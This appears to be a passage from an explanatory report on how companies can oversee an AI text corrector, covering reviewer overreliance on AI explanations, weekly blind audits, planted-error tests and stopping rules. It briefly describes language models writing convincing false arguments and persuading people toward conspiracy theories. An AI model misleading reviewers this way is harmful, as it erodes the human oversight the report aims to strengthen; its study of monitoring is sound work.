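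The warning marked the information as unverified and gave the writer a way to check it. Unlike a typical corrector's explanation, it gave no reason to believe the edit.

In an earlier test of InkSync, with usable data from 52 people, some participants could accept suggestions marked in the email, while others had to copy them from an ordinary chat window. Marked suggestions made editing faster, and people preferred them. But the finished emails contained 11.6 typos and informal phrases on average, compared with 12.8 for the chat window, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Marking changes saves reviewers from having to compare two texts, but this test doesn't show that it helps them judge the changes.

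### Written explanations and source material

Two experiments compared written explanations directly with sources. In one, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which people write statements to fool others. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both of these, or two ChatGPT arguments, one for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

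Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, all with two possible answers, along with a fictional AI's answers. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to real and relevant sources, both, or neither.

The table shows how often people's final answers matched the machine's. Some groups in the experiment by Si and colleagues did not see ChatGPT's verdict, so their figures show how often they reached the same verdict on their own.

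| Experiment and display | Matched when the machine was right | Matched when the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: claim alone | 61% | 51% |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% |
| Passages | 79% | 46% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 44% |
| Kim and colleagues: answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Links and explanation | 80% | 77% |

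The right-hand column matters most for oversight, because it shows how often people ended up with the machine's error. Explanations raised this share in both experiments, and sources lowered it. Adding an explanation to the sources raised it again. Si and colleagues had only 16 people in each group, so their smaller differences could be due to chance.

Overall accuracy hides how often reviewers miss the machine's errors. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people judged 74% of claims correctly after reading explanations and 73% after reading passages. Explanations look like the better choice because they took 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 for passages. On the figures in the table, they also produce higher overall accuracy than passages whenever the machine is right more than about 70% of the time. A company that measures only how often its reviewers end up with the right text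 would therefore favour explanations more strongly as its corrector improved, even if its reviewers were catching fewer of the corrector's errors.

People who rejected a wrong explanation had often noticed that it contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. For example, one of Theta's outputs included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People's final answers were correct 30% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result still suggests that reviewers are more likely to accept a bad edit when its explanation is consistent.

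Seeing ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim made people less likely to follow its errors, but also less likely to agree with it when it was right. The model could write a convincing case for a false claim. For example, its supporting argument stated as fact that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, while its opposing argument correctly placed him fifth. Many participants chose the more convincing argument. A reviewer who had the list of career wins could check Torre's rank directly instead of choosing between arguments.

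Links help only people who open them, and 189 of Theta's 308 users never did. When Theta was wrong and had provided links, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The people who clicked may already have been more careful. Links also made people more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong, so a reviewer can be reassured by a link she hasn't opened. A corrector's screen should show the relevant passage, with a link to the rest of the document.

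### Whether checking becomes cheaper

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations often fail because they help someone make a decision only to the extent that they let her verify the machine's answer. Describing how the machine reached that answer matters much less, at least for a single decision. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions, so it does not cover using an edit record to find the cause of an error.

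Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asked whether a person and a machine together did better than either alone. The team did better in the five comparisons where the explanation let the person verify the answer. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three a confidence score without an explanation produced the same result. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known.

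Their examples show why the form of an explanation matters less than the question being answered. If a machine answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader can quickly confirm it. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the review, which ends by calling the film terrible. Likewise, a source passage can show whether an edit to a notice period is correct, but not whether "the customer was unhappy" should be changed to "the customer was angry".

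*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits rather than inevitably deferring to machines. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it carefully.

Five experiments tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. In the first, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the suggested exit. The other half also saw a highlighted route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference.

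In later experiments in the series, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. A highlighted line, for example, takes less effort to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

The two papers agree on the main point, and Fok and Weld cite the maze results as support, but they measure success differently. Vasconcelos and colleagues count how often people accept wrong suggestions, while Fok and Weld ask for a team that outperforms both of its members. A display could reduce the number of bad edits that reviewers approve and still fail Fok and Weld's test if reviewers also rejected too many good ones.

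Both papers suggest that showing a company's reviewers the source passage helps most when the source is long. Finding clause 14.2 in an 80-page contract takes time, so putting it beside the edit saves the reviewer most of the work. A written reason that doesn't quote the clause saves almost none, because the reviewer still has to find it. If the source is a three-line email, the reviewer can read it as quickly as any explanation. The results on pay suggest that how much reviewers benefit from checking matters too. A reviewer whose manager counts only completed items has a reason to skip even a passage shown beside the edit.

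Lijo's model of checking likewise predicts that fewer errors go undetected when outputs are easier to verify, but his experiment with AI reviewers did not test this prediction.

Confidence scores are quick to read, but they don't make answers easier to verify. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some ways of presenting a model's uncertainty help people decide when to rely on it and others don't. Reviewers can use low scores to decide what to check first, but a high score is a poor reason to approve an edit, as the 0.98 in the contract example shows.

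### Telling information from persuasion

A company can test whether its explanations inform reviewers or merely persuade them by giving reviewers a mix of good and bad edits, half with explanations and half without. If the explanations inform, reviewers will accept more of the good edits and fewer of the bad ones. If they only persuade, reviewers will accept more of both.

By this test, Theta's links informed people. Without an explanation, they raised agreement with correct answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Explanations without links were somewhat more persuasive when they were true, raising agreement with correct answers by 11 points, but they also raised agreement with wrong answers by 5.

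A stricter test would give another group of reviewers fluent reasons without evidence, such as "Changed for consistency with the source documents." If those reasons raised acceptance as much as the real ones, something other than the content of the real ones would be convincing reviewers.

Asking reviewers which display they find most helpful won't show which one actually helps them. When Theta explained its answers without links, participants rated how well it justified them at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, whether the answers were correct or wrong. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which language models were told to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could substantially change people's beliefs in either direction,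 and people rated a model as more informative when it argued *for* the conspiracy. Unlike a corrector, those models were instructed to persuade, but a display that reviewers like may still mislead them.

### Claims the corrector left alone

Even perfect explanations of edits would leave most of the problem unsolved, because a corrector explains only what it changes. If the verifier accepts a wrong liability limit, the reviewer sees no mark on that sentence and gets no reason or source passage for it.

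In the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues, roughly 500 wrong claims remained after correction, and the verifier was still rejecting only 49 of them. It had accepted nearly all the others from the start, so explanations of edits could have helped reviewers with perhaps a tenth of these errors.

The obvious remedy is to show evidence for unchanged claims as well. Laban and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, because InkSync helped people check only machine-written text, but factual errors also appeared in emails that people edited by hand.

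The difficulty is reading time. Participants took an average of 44 seconds to check a claim in InkSync, including any web searches. At that pace, a summary with 30 claims, of which the corrector changed three, would take:

| What the reviewer checks | Claims | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Edited claims only | 3 | 2 minutes |
| Edited claims and nine unchanged ones with an amount, date or condition | 12 | 9 minutes |
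| Every claim | 30 | 22 minutes |

Review time depends heavily on how much evidence the reviewer is shown. With ten passages per claim, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues, checking all 30 claims would take 76 minutes. Even then, the reviewer would not read everything. People in the experiment spent two and a half minutes per claim on passages totaling nearly 1,900 words, so they must have skimmed. One 25-word quotation per claim would total only 750 words, or about three minutes of ordinary reading, although comparing each quotation with its claim would take longer.

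Whether the time is well spent depends on how many errors remain. If 3.2% of the 27 unchanged claims are wrong, as in the cardiology audit, and the reviewer catches half of the errors, she would find one error for every 46 minutes spent on them. If only one claim in 300 were wrong, each error would take her more than seven hours to find. That much time might be acceptable for a contract that could commit the company for another year, but not for the minutes of a routine meeting.

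One weakness of short quotations is that the software might choose the wrong one. Si and colleagues found that even when the search returned ten passages, it missed some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. A quotation beside a claim also cannot reveal an omission.

### Choosing a display

For a document that matters, the evidence favours a screen with one short source passage beside each edit and each risky unchanged claim, in the same format. Using one format for both also avoids the problem that the spell-checker experiment revealed, where marks on some errors may have drawn attention away from the rest. The support for each part of this design varies:

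| Display choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Show the source passage beside the edit | Moderate. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers in two experiments, clearly in the larger one, but neither used corrected documents |
| Include the document's version and date | Untested here, but cheap, and the contract error shows why it matters |
| Warn about new information and add a separate audit | Moderate. One experiment with 35 people and an unusually high error rate found a large gain |
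| Hide the written reason until the reviewer has read the passage | Weak. Explanations made sources less effective in both experiments, but neither tested the order |
| Flag edits whose reason or passage contradicts them | Weak. The main result comes from three faulty explanations |
| Mark changes in the text | Good for speed and for knowing what the machine did, weak for catching errors |
| Show evidence for risky unchanged claims | Untested here, but most missed errors are in unchanged text |
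| Present arguments on both sides | Weak. Use them when sources conflict, with a quotation for each side |
| Show a confidence score | Mixed. Use low scores to choose what to check first, and don't treat high scores as a reason to approve |

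## Testing the corrector and the reviewers together

A company that has chosen a corrector, a rule for selecting outputs and a screen for its reviewers still doesn't know its escape rate. It can't determine that rate from the verifier's score or from the approval and edit numbers that managers usually see.

Suppose a company's assistant answers 10,000 customer questions a week. The corrector edits 800 of the answers, and reviewers read only those 800. If 3% of the edited answers are still wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would approve 98.2%, and one who clicked "approve" without reading would approve 100%. The best and worst reviewers' approval rates would differ by only three percentage points, and a few needless rejections could hide that difference.

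The number of edits is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 800 a week to 400, the drafting model may have improved, or the verifier may have stopped running on half the answers. A rise could mean worse drafts or more false alarms.

### A weekly blind audit

The company can estimate its escape rate in six steps:

1. Write down what counts as a wrong answer. Auditors should record separately whether a statement is false or only unsupported.
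2. Save a copy of every answer as it leaves the corrector, before a reviewer sees it.
3. At the end of the week, draw answers at random from two groups, edited and unedited.
4. Give an expert the questions, answers and source documents in mixed order, without the edits, the verifier's verdicts or the reviewers' decisions. The expert should also look up facts that the sources may have wrong.
5. Multiply the error rate in each group by the size of the group.
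6. Compare the sampled answers with the versions that went out, to see which errors the reviewers removed and whether they added any.

In the example, the auditor reads 300 answers from each group:

| | Edited | Unedited | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the week | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Audited | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Found wrong | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 12 |
| Projected wrong before review | 24 | 92 | 116 |
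| 95% interval | 11 to 45 | 19 to 266 | 42 to 291 |
| Projected wrong after review | 10 | 92 | 102 |
| 95% interval | 4 to 18 | 19 to 266 | 28 to 276 |

The last two rows assume that reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the edited answers. If $N_e$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of edited and unedited answers, $p_e$ and $p_u$ their error rates, and $c$ the reviewers' catch rate, the escape rate is:

$$\frac{N_e\,p_e(1-c)+N_u\,p_u}{N_e+N_u}=\frac{800\times0.03\times0.4+9{,}200\times0.01}{10{,}000}\approx1.0\%$$

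Review removes about 14 of the 116 wrong answers. Perfect reviewers would remove only 24, because the other 92 are in answers that nobody reads. It is still better to start with the edited answers, since reading another 800 answers drawn at random from the unedited group would remove only about five errors. To remove many more, the company has to identify the riskier unedited answers.

Weighting each group by its size is essential. Pooling the two samples gives 12 errors in 600 answers, or 2%, which would mean 200 wrong answers a week instead of 116. In the blind audit by Masimov and colleagues, pooling would have overstated the error rate by a factor of about 1.6, not roughly three as their paper claims.

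A company can also group its answers by a model's confidence score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the estimate holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, because it depends on random sampling within each group and on the weights. Without random sampling, the company could conclude from the 600 verdicts only that at least 12 answers were wrong and at least 588 were right.

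### How wide the intervals are

The escape rate in the example could be from about 0.3% to 2.8%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unedited answers, where each error the auditor finds represents about 31 errors in the week. If the auditor had happened to find one error instead of three, the estimate for that group would have been 31 wrong answers instead of 92.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many audits. If the company audits 300 unedited answers a week for four weeks and finds 12 errors in 1,200, the interval for that group narrows to between 48 and 160 wrong answers a week. Combining weeks is valid only if the system and the questions stayed much the same.

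These intervals also assume that the company chose the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks the running total every day and stops when it looks good will tend to stop when chance has made the results look better than they should. Confidence sequences are intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them, but they need more audits. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested them on 30,908 image labels, about 8% of which were wrong. The two methods it proposes needed medians of 1,394 and 1,539 audits to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, whereas a simple random sample of a fixed size would have needed roughly 750.

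Using a language model as the auditor allows larger samples, but when errors are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real errors it finds. Suppose a model finds 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. It would flag about 265 of the 9,200 unedited answers, 182 of them correct answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which addresses a similar problem in content moderation, recommends measuring the model's error rates on a random part of the same sample. Convenient test cases could give the wrong rates, because the model may do worse on the material that matters most.

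### Planted errors

A company needs data to support the 60% catch rate. Comparing the audited answers with the released ones gives a first estimate, but it rests on only nine errors. If reviewers had removed five of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 21% to 86%. The company can get a larger sample by adding 25 prepared wrong answers to the reviewers' queue each week, which gives 100 results in four weeks. If reviewers catch 60 of those, the interval is 50% to 70%. That is precise enough here because it moves the estimate of 102 wrong answers by only two or three in either direction.

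Airports have done this for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes early software that inserted fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and stored each screener's responses for the US Federal Aviation Administration. This technique, threat image projection, is now common worldwide. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of data from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million planted items. The target rate was 2.9% of bags.

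The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted items also tended to do better in the covert tests, so scores on planted items did reflect the ability to find real ones. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones. A company should treat its score on planted errors as a probable overestimate, and use it more to track changes over time than as an exact catch rate.

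A company should also collect enough data before judging individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted items per screener to separate stronger screeners from weaker ones with a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Decisions that affect someone's job need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 items. If the company in the example has five reviewers, each sees about five planted errors a week and would need 20 weeks to reach 100. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an earlier study, also recommends combining data to get a large enough sample and using a large library of items that resemble the real threats.

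### Making planted errors realistic

Planted errors are usually too easy to find at first. Litvak built a list of 62 types of error before planting any in psychology papers, but AI models found the first set so easily that it was useless as a test. He made harder ones by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

Planted errors work best when they are modeled on the real errors that blind audits find. If a third of the real errors are missing conditions, a third of the planted ones should be too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure detection of only the kinds of error planted, so a test that plants only wrong figures can't show how often reviewers miss an absent exception.

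Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model spoil good answers by reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for a related one, or inverting a condition. One deletion removed the part of a database command that limited it to inactive accounts, so the command would have erased every account. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the change had made the answer wrong in 92% of 64 answers to technical questions, but in only 59% of 32 pieces of creative writing. An expert therefore has to confirm each planted error, because if a tenth of them are not errors, a perfect reviewer will score 90%.

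A company should also run each planted answer through the verifier and keep only those that pass. Otherwise the test will include blatant errors that the corrector would have removed before a reviewer saw them.

Planted errors can also contain clues that give them away. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images containing planted items and judged that 34% had visible faults or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The paper warns that screeners could learn to look for the faults instead of the weapons. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, one kind of planted error replaced a company's figure with another company's, so the same number appeared twice in the draft. The reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. To avoid leaving a similar clue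 in a contract summary, someone who changes the notice period must also change any deadline calculated from it.

Some reviewers will learn to recognise the planted items. At the airport, screeners found a larger share of them over the four years. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year, but Buser and colleagues still could not tell how much of the improvement was skill and how much was familiarity. A company can separate skill from familiarity by comparing old items with new ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the old errors and 60% of the new ones, the lower figure is the better estimate of how well they catch real errors. The company should also avoid giveaways such as a special customer name or a fixed time of day.

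Planting errors may also lead reviewers to catch a larger share of errors than usual during the test, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Adding 25 planted errors to the 24 real ones raises the share of the queue that is wrong from 3% to about 6%. Planting fewer errors over a longer period reduces this distortion.

### Keeping planted errors out of released text

Planted errors are safest in answers that have no recipient. The company can write a wrong answer to an old question and queue it under a case number that looks ordinary to the reviewer, while the release software blocks it from being sent. The software should block every answer that isn't labeled as real, so that a lost label holds back a real answer rather than releasing a false one. Because the whole answer is prepared in advance, an expert can also inspect it before it enters the queue.

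If the company instead alters a live answer, it must restore the original after the reviewer's decision and have it reviewed again. Similarly, when an airport screener spots a planted item, the system removes it and the screener has to inspect the bag again. Either way, the company must keep planted text out of the search index, any training data and the statistics on real edits.

The company should also wait until a reviewer has dealt with an answer before telling her whether it was a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who get used to fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted item. Similarly, a reviewer who objects to an answer and immediately learns that it wasn't a test may withdraw a valid objection.

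The queue needs correct answers as well, including some that the corrector has heavily edited, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* calculates that 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measure reviewers' skill ($d'$) with a standard error of about 0.25. With 400 correct cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. That is precise enough to tell a weak team from a strong one, but not to detect a slight decline from one quarter to the next.

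### Testing the whole chain, and testing it with a part missing

To test the corrector and the reviewers together, the company has to plant errors in drafts before the corrector sees them and count how many remain in the final answers. Errors planted in the reviewers' queue test only the reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind for companies that use AI agents to do research: the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This measure is better than multiplying the corrector's miss rate by the reviewers', which assumes that the errors the corrector misses are no harder for people to catch than the rest. It also counts errors in the unedited answers that reviewers never see.

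A company can come closer to the airport's covert tests by using the normal customer channel to ask questions its experts can already answer, such as ones about a policy that changed last week or a product with an unusual exception. Any errors are the system's own, including search failures and bad corrections, and only the tester receives them.

Reviewers should sometimes work without the corrector too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation that spends less on practice and training as its automated checker improves. In a simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raised the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker was running. But when the strong checker failed, people caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation that had kept the weak one. These numbers come from assumptions about how skills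 fade, and nobody has measured the effect in a company. A company could test its own reviewers with little effort by giving them a batch of uncorrected drafts with planted errors once a quarter. The results would help it decide whether reviewers could cover for the corrector during an outage or whether it should plan to suspend the service.

### Errors that the auditors miss

Auditors can miss errors too, so the 12 wrong answers they found in the sample of 600 are a minimum. A second auditor makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed, using a method biologists developed to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go. If half of the next catch carries a mark, the first catch must have been about half of the population. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using the same idea in 1992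 to estimate the number of undiscovered faults.

Suppose a second auditor reads the same 600 answers without seeing the first auditor's results. She finds ten wrong answers, six of which are among the first auditor's 12. She has found half of his errors, so she probably finds about half of all errors, and her ten suggest a total of 20. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers the two readers found and $m$ is the number they both found:

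$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{12\times10}{6}=20$$

The two auditors found 16 different errors out of an estimated 20, so about four remain unseen. The first auditor found only 12. If the errors he missed are spread across the two groups like the ones he found, the count of wrong answers rises from 116 to about 193 before review, and from 102 to about 169 after review.

The estimate is rough. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version for small samples gives 19.4, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 25. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six such methods in simulated code inspections, mainly by whether they led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. It found Chapman's the best for two readers, partly because it allows one to be better than the other. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models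 for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the methods on real inspections and found that the estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors.

These estimates are too low because both readers find the same easy errors. For example, if there are 30 errors, ten easy and 20 hard, and each reader catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, each finds 13 on average. They have about nine in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 19 instead of 30 because the large overlap makes the readers look more thorough than they are.

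Two auditors can miss the same error if they check answers against the same file. If the refund policy in that file is out of date, for example, both will accept the wrong refund period, and the estimate won't include that error. A third reader with the same file wouldn't help. One of the two auditors should therefore work from independent sources, such as the live contract register or the staff who own the policy.

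A language model makes a poor reviewer if it resembles the corrector. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to choose between a repaired answer and one that was still wrong. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix by itself, but 72.2% on problems it could fix only with a hint. Some of that gap may reflect harder problems, but the result suggests that a model is worse at spotting errors it can't correct by itself.

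Customers can point out some problems that both auditors miss. In real conversations, the larger model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested resolved 70% of the problems without seeing the user's complaint and 89% after seeing it. The exact gain is uncertain because the AI judge that decided which problems were resolved agreed only weakly with a human on these conversations. Auditors can still check their work against complaints. If customers keep reporting a kind of error that never appears in the audits, both auditors are probably missing it.

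### How many clean audits justify less review

Suppose the company wants to stop reviewing edited answers about opening hours and is willing to accept an error rate below 0.5%. The evidence it needs is a long run of audits without an error. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $k$ random answers are all correct is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean audits needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$:

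$$k=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For 0.5%, that is about 600 audits, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. Lijo applies the rule to his economic threshold for checking, 0.85% in his main example, and gets 352 audits.

The company can still reduce review if the sample contains an error, but it needs more audits first. It needs about 4.7/$p$ audits with one error and about 6.3/$p$ with two, so for a limit of 0.5% the total rises from 600 to about 950 and then to 1,260. The company must not restart the count after each error until it gets a clean run. If 1% of answers are wrong, the chance of 300 clean audits in a row is 5% on the first attempt, but the chance of getting at least one such run in ten attempts is about 40%.

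The audits also have to be independent. Lijo's drafting model produced 140 correct briefs in a row, which by this rule puts its error rate below 2.1%. But he points out that the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated briefs. Similarly, 600 answers to the same three questions about Sunday opening would be weak evidence of accuracy on questions about holidays.

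Auditors also miss errors, which raises the number of audits needed further. If they find only 60% of errors, as the first auditor in the example probably did, a run of clean audits limits only the rate of errors they can detect, and the company needs about 5/$p$ audits instead of 3/$p$. For a limit of 0.5%, that is 1,000 audits. At nine minutes each, they would take 150 hours, which may cost more than the review they are meant to replace. For errors that could do serious harm, the limit might be one in 10,000. That requires at least 30,000 clean audits, so most companies will never be able to justify less review this way.

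Any change to the model, the prompt, the verifier's threshold or the source documents restarts the count of clean audits, because the earlier audits tested a different system. Suppose a company has 600 clean audits when the vendor updates the corrector. If the next 50 answers are also correct, the company can conclude only that the new version's error rate is below about 6%, not below 0.5% as it could if all 650 answers came from the same version. Rewording the prompt can matter as much as changing the model, since a prompt that asks for shorter answers may lead the corrector to drop conditions.

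A company that restarted all its testing after every small update would never finish. It can fix the model version in its contract with the vendor, group its changes into a few releases a year, and restart only the tests that a change affects. For example, a new refund policy restarts the count for answers about refunds but not the one for opening hours. Rerunning a fixed set of old questions after each update helps the company spot problems, but it can't count those answers as fresh audits because it has probably adjusted the system until it answered them correctly. The company also needs to measure the catch rate again when it brings in new reviewers or a new review screen.

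### When to stop automatic release

The company should decide in advance which test results would make it stop sending answers without human review. One error is enough if it could cause serious, permanent harm and its cause could recur. For example, if an answer gives a wrong dose copied from an outdated leaflet, every other answer that used the leaflet may contain the same error.

Less serious errors have to be counted against a limit, and a single weekly audit often misses an error rate that is too high. Suppose the limit for unedited answers is 0.5%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain one or two errors on average. If the company stops release whenever it finds five or more, it will do so needlessly in only about 2% of weeks. But if the true rate is 1%, it will stop release in only 18% of weeks. The three errors the auditor found in the example would not stop release, though they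 are a reason to audit more answers the next week. Adding up four weeks and stopping at 11 errors in 1,200 answers works better. This catches an error rate of 1% about 65% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm.

When the company stops automatic release, it can go back to the previous version of the system, replace the affected answers with a fallback message, or limit the stop to one topic. It doesn't have to send every answer to a person, and the reviewers in the example, who read 800 answers a week, could not read 10,000. The company should restart automatic release only after it has found the cause and passed a new set of audits.

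### Finding other answers with the same fault

Suppose one of the nine wrong edited answers tells a customer she has 14 days to return a coat. The draft had the correct period, 30 days, and the edit record shows that the corrector changed it to match a policy the company replaced in the spring. Someone can then search the records for other answers checked against the old policy, and might find 22 more edited answers and 130 unedited ones. The unedited answers matter just as much because a draft that already gave the old period would have passed as fully supported.

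The company can search the records for more than the document version. If a new prompt caused the error, the company should check everything the corrector produced with that prompt. If the corrector dropped an exception, the company should check other deletions containing "unless" or "except". If it finds no common cause in the records, it can rerun the same inputs 20 or 30 times to see whether the error is rare or frequent.

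Errors found in this way should not go into the weekly estimate. The company went looking for them, so they are not a random sample, and including them would make the escape rate appear to jump in every week with a thorough investigation.

### Whom to tell

The company should first notify people who received the wrong answer and can still act on the correction. The customer with the coat needs to know that she has 30 days and that the earlier message was wrong. Quietly changing the text in her account would not help if she has already given the coat away or reluctantly kept it. The company may also have to honour what it told her.

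The owner of the policy document and the team that runs the search index need to know about the error because they can remove its cause. The reviewers need to know so that they don't approve the same error again. If the corrector is at fault, the vendor should get the edit record with the customer's personal details removed.

The law sometimes requires the company to notify others. If an answer discloses one customer's personal data to another, the GDPR normally requires the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider and the authorities.

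The company should also keep a permanent log of every error in released text. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which deals with AI-generated research work, proposes recording the kind of human review the output had, how much AI systems helped with that review, the defect, its severity and how long it took to find. For corrected text, the company should also record whether the error was in the draft or was introduced by the corrector. Last month's answers have had less time to draw complaints than last year's, so they will tend to look better even if they are no more accurate. A fair comparison counts only errors found within the same period after release, such as 90 days.
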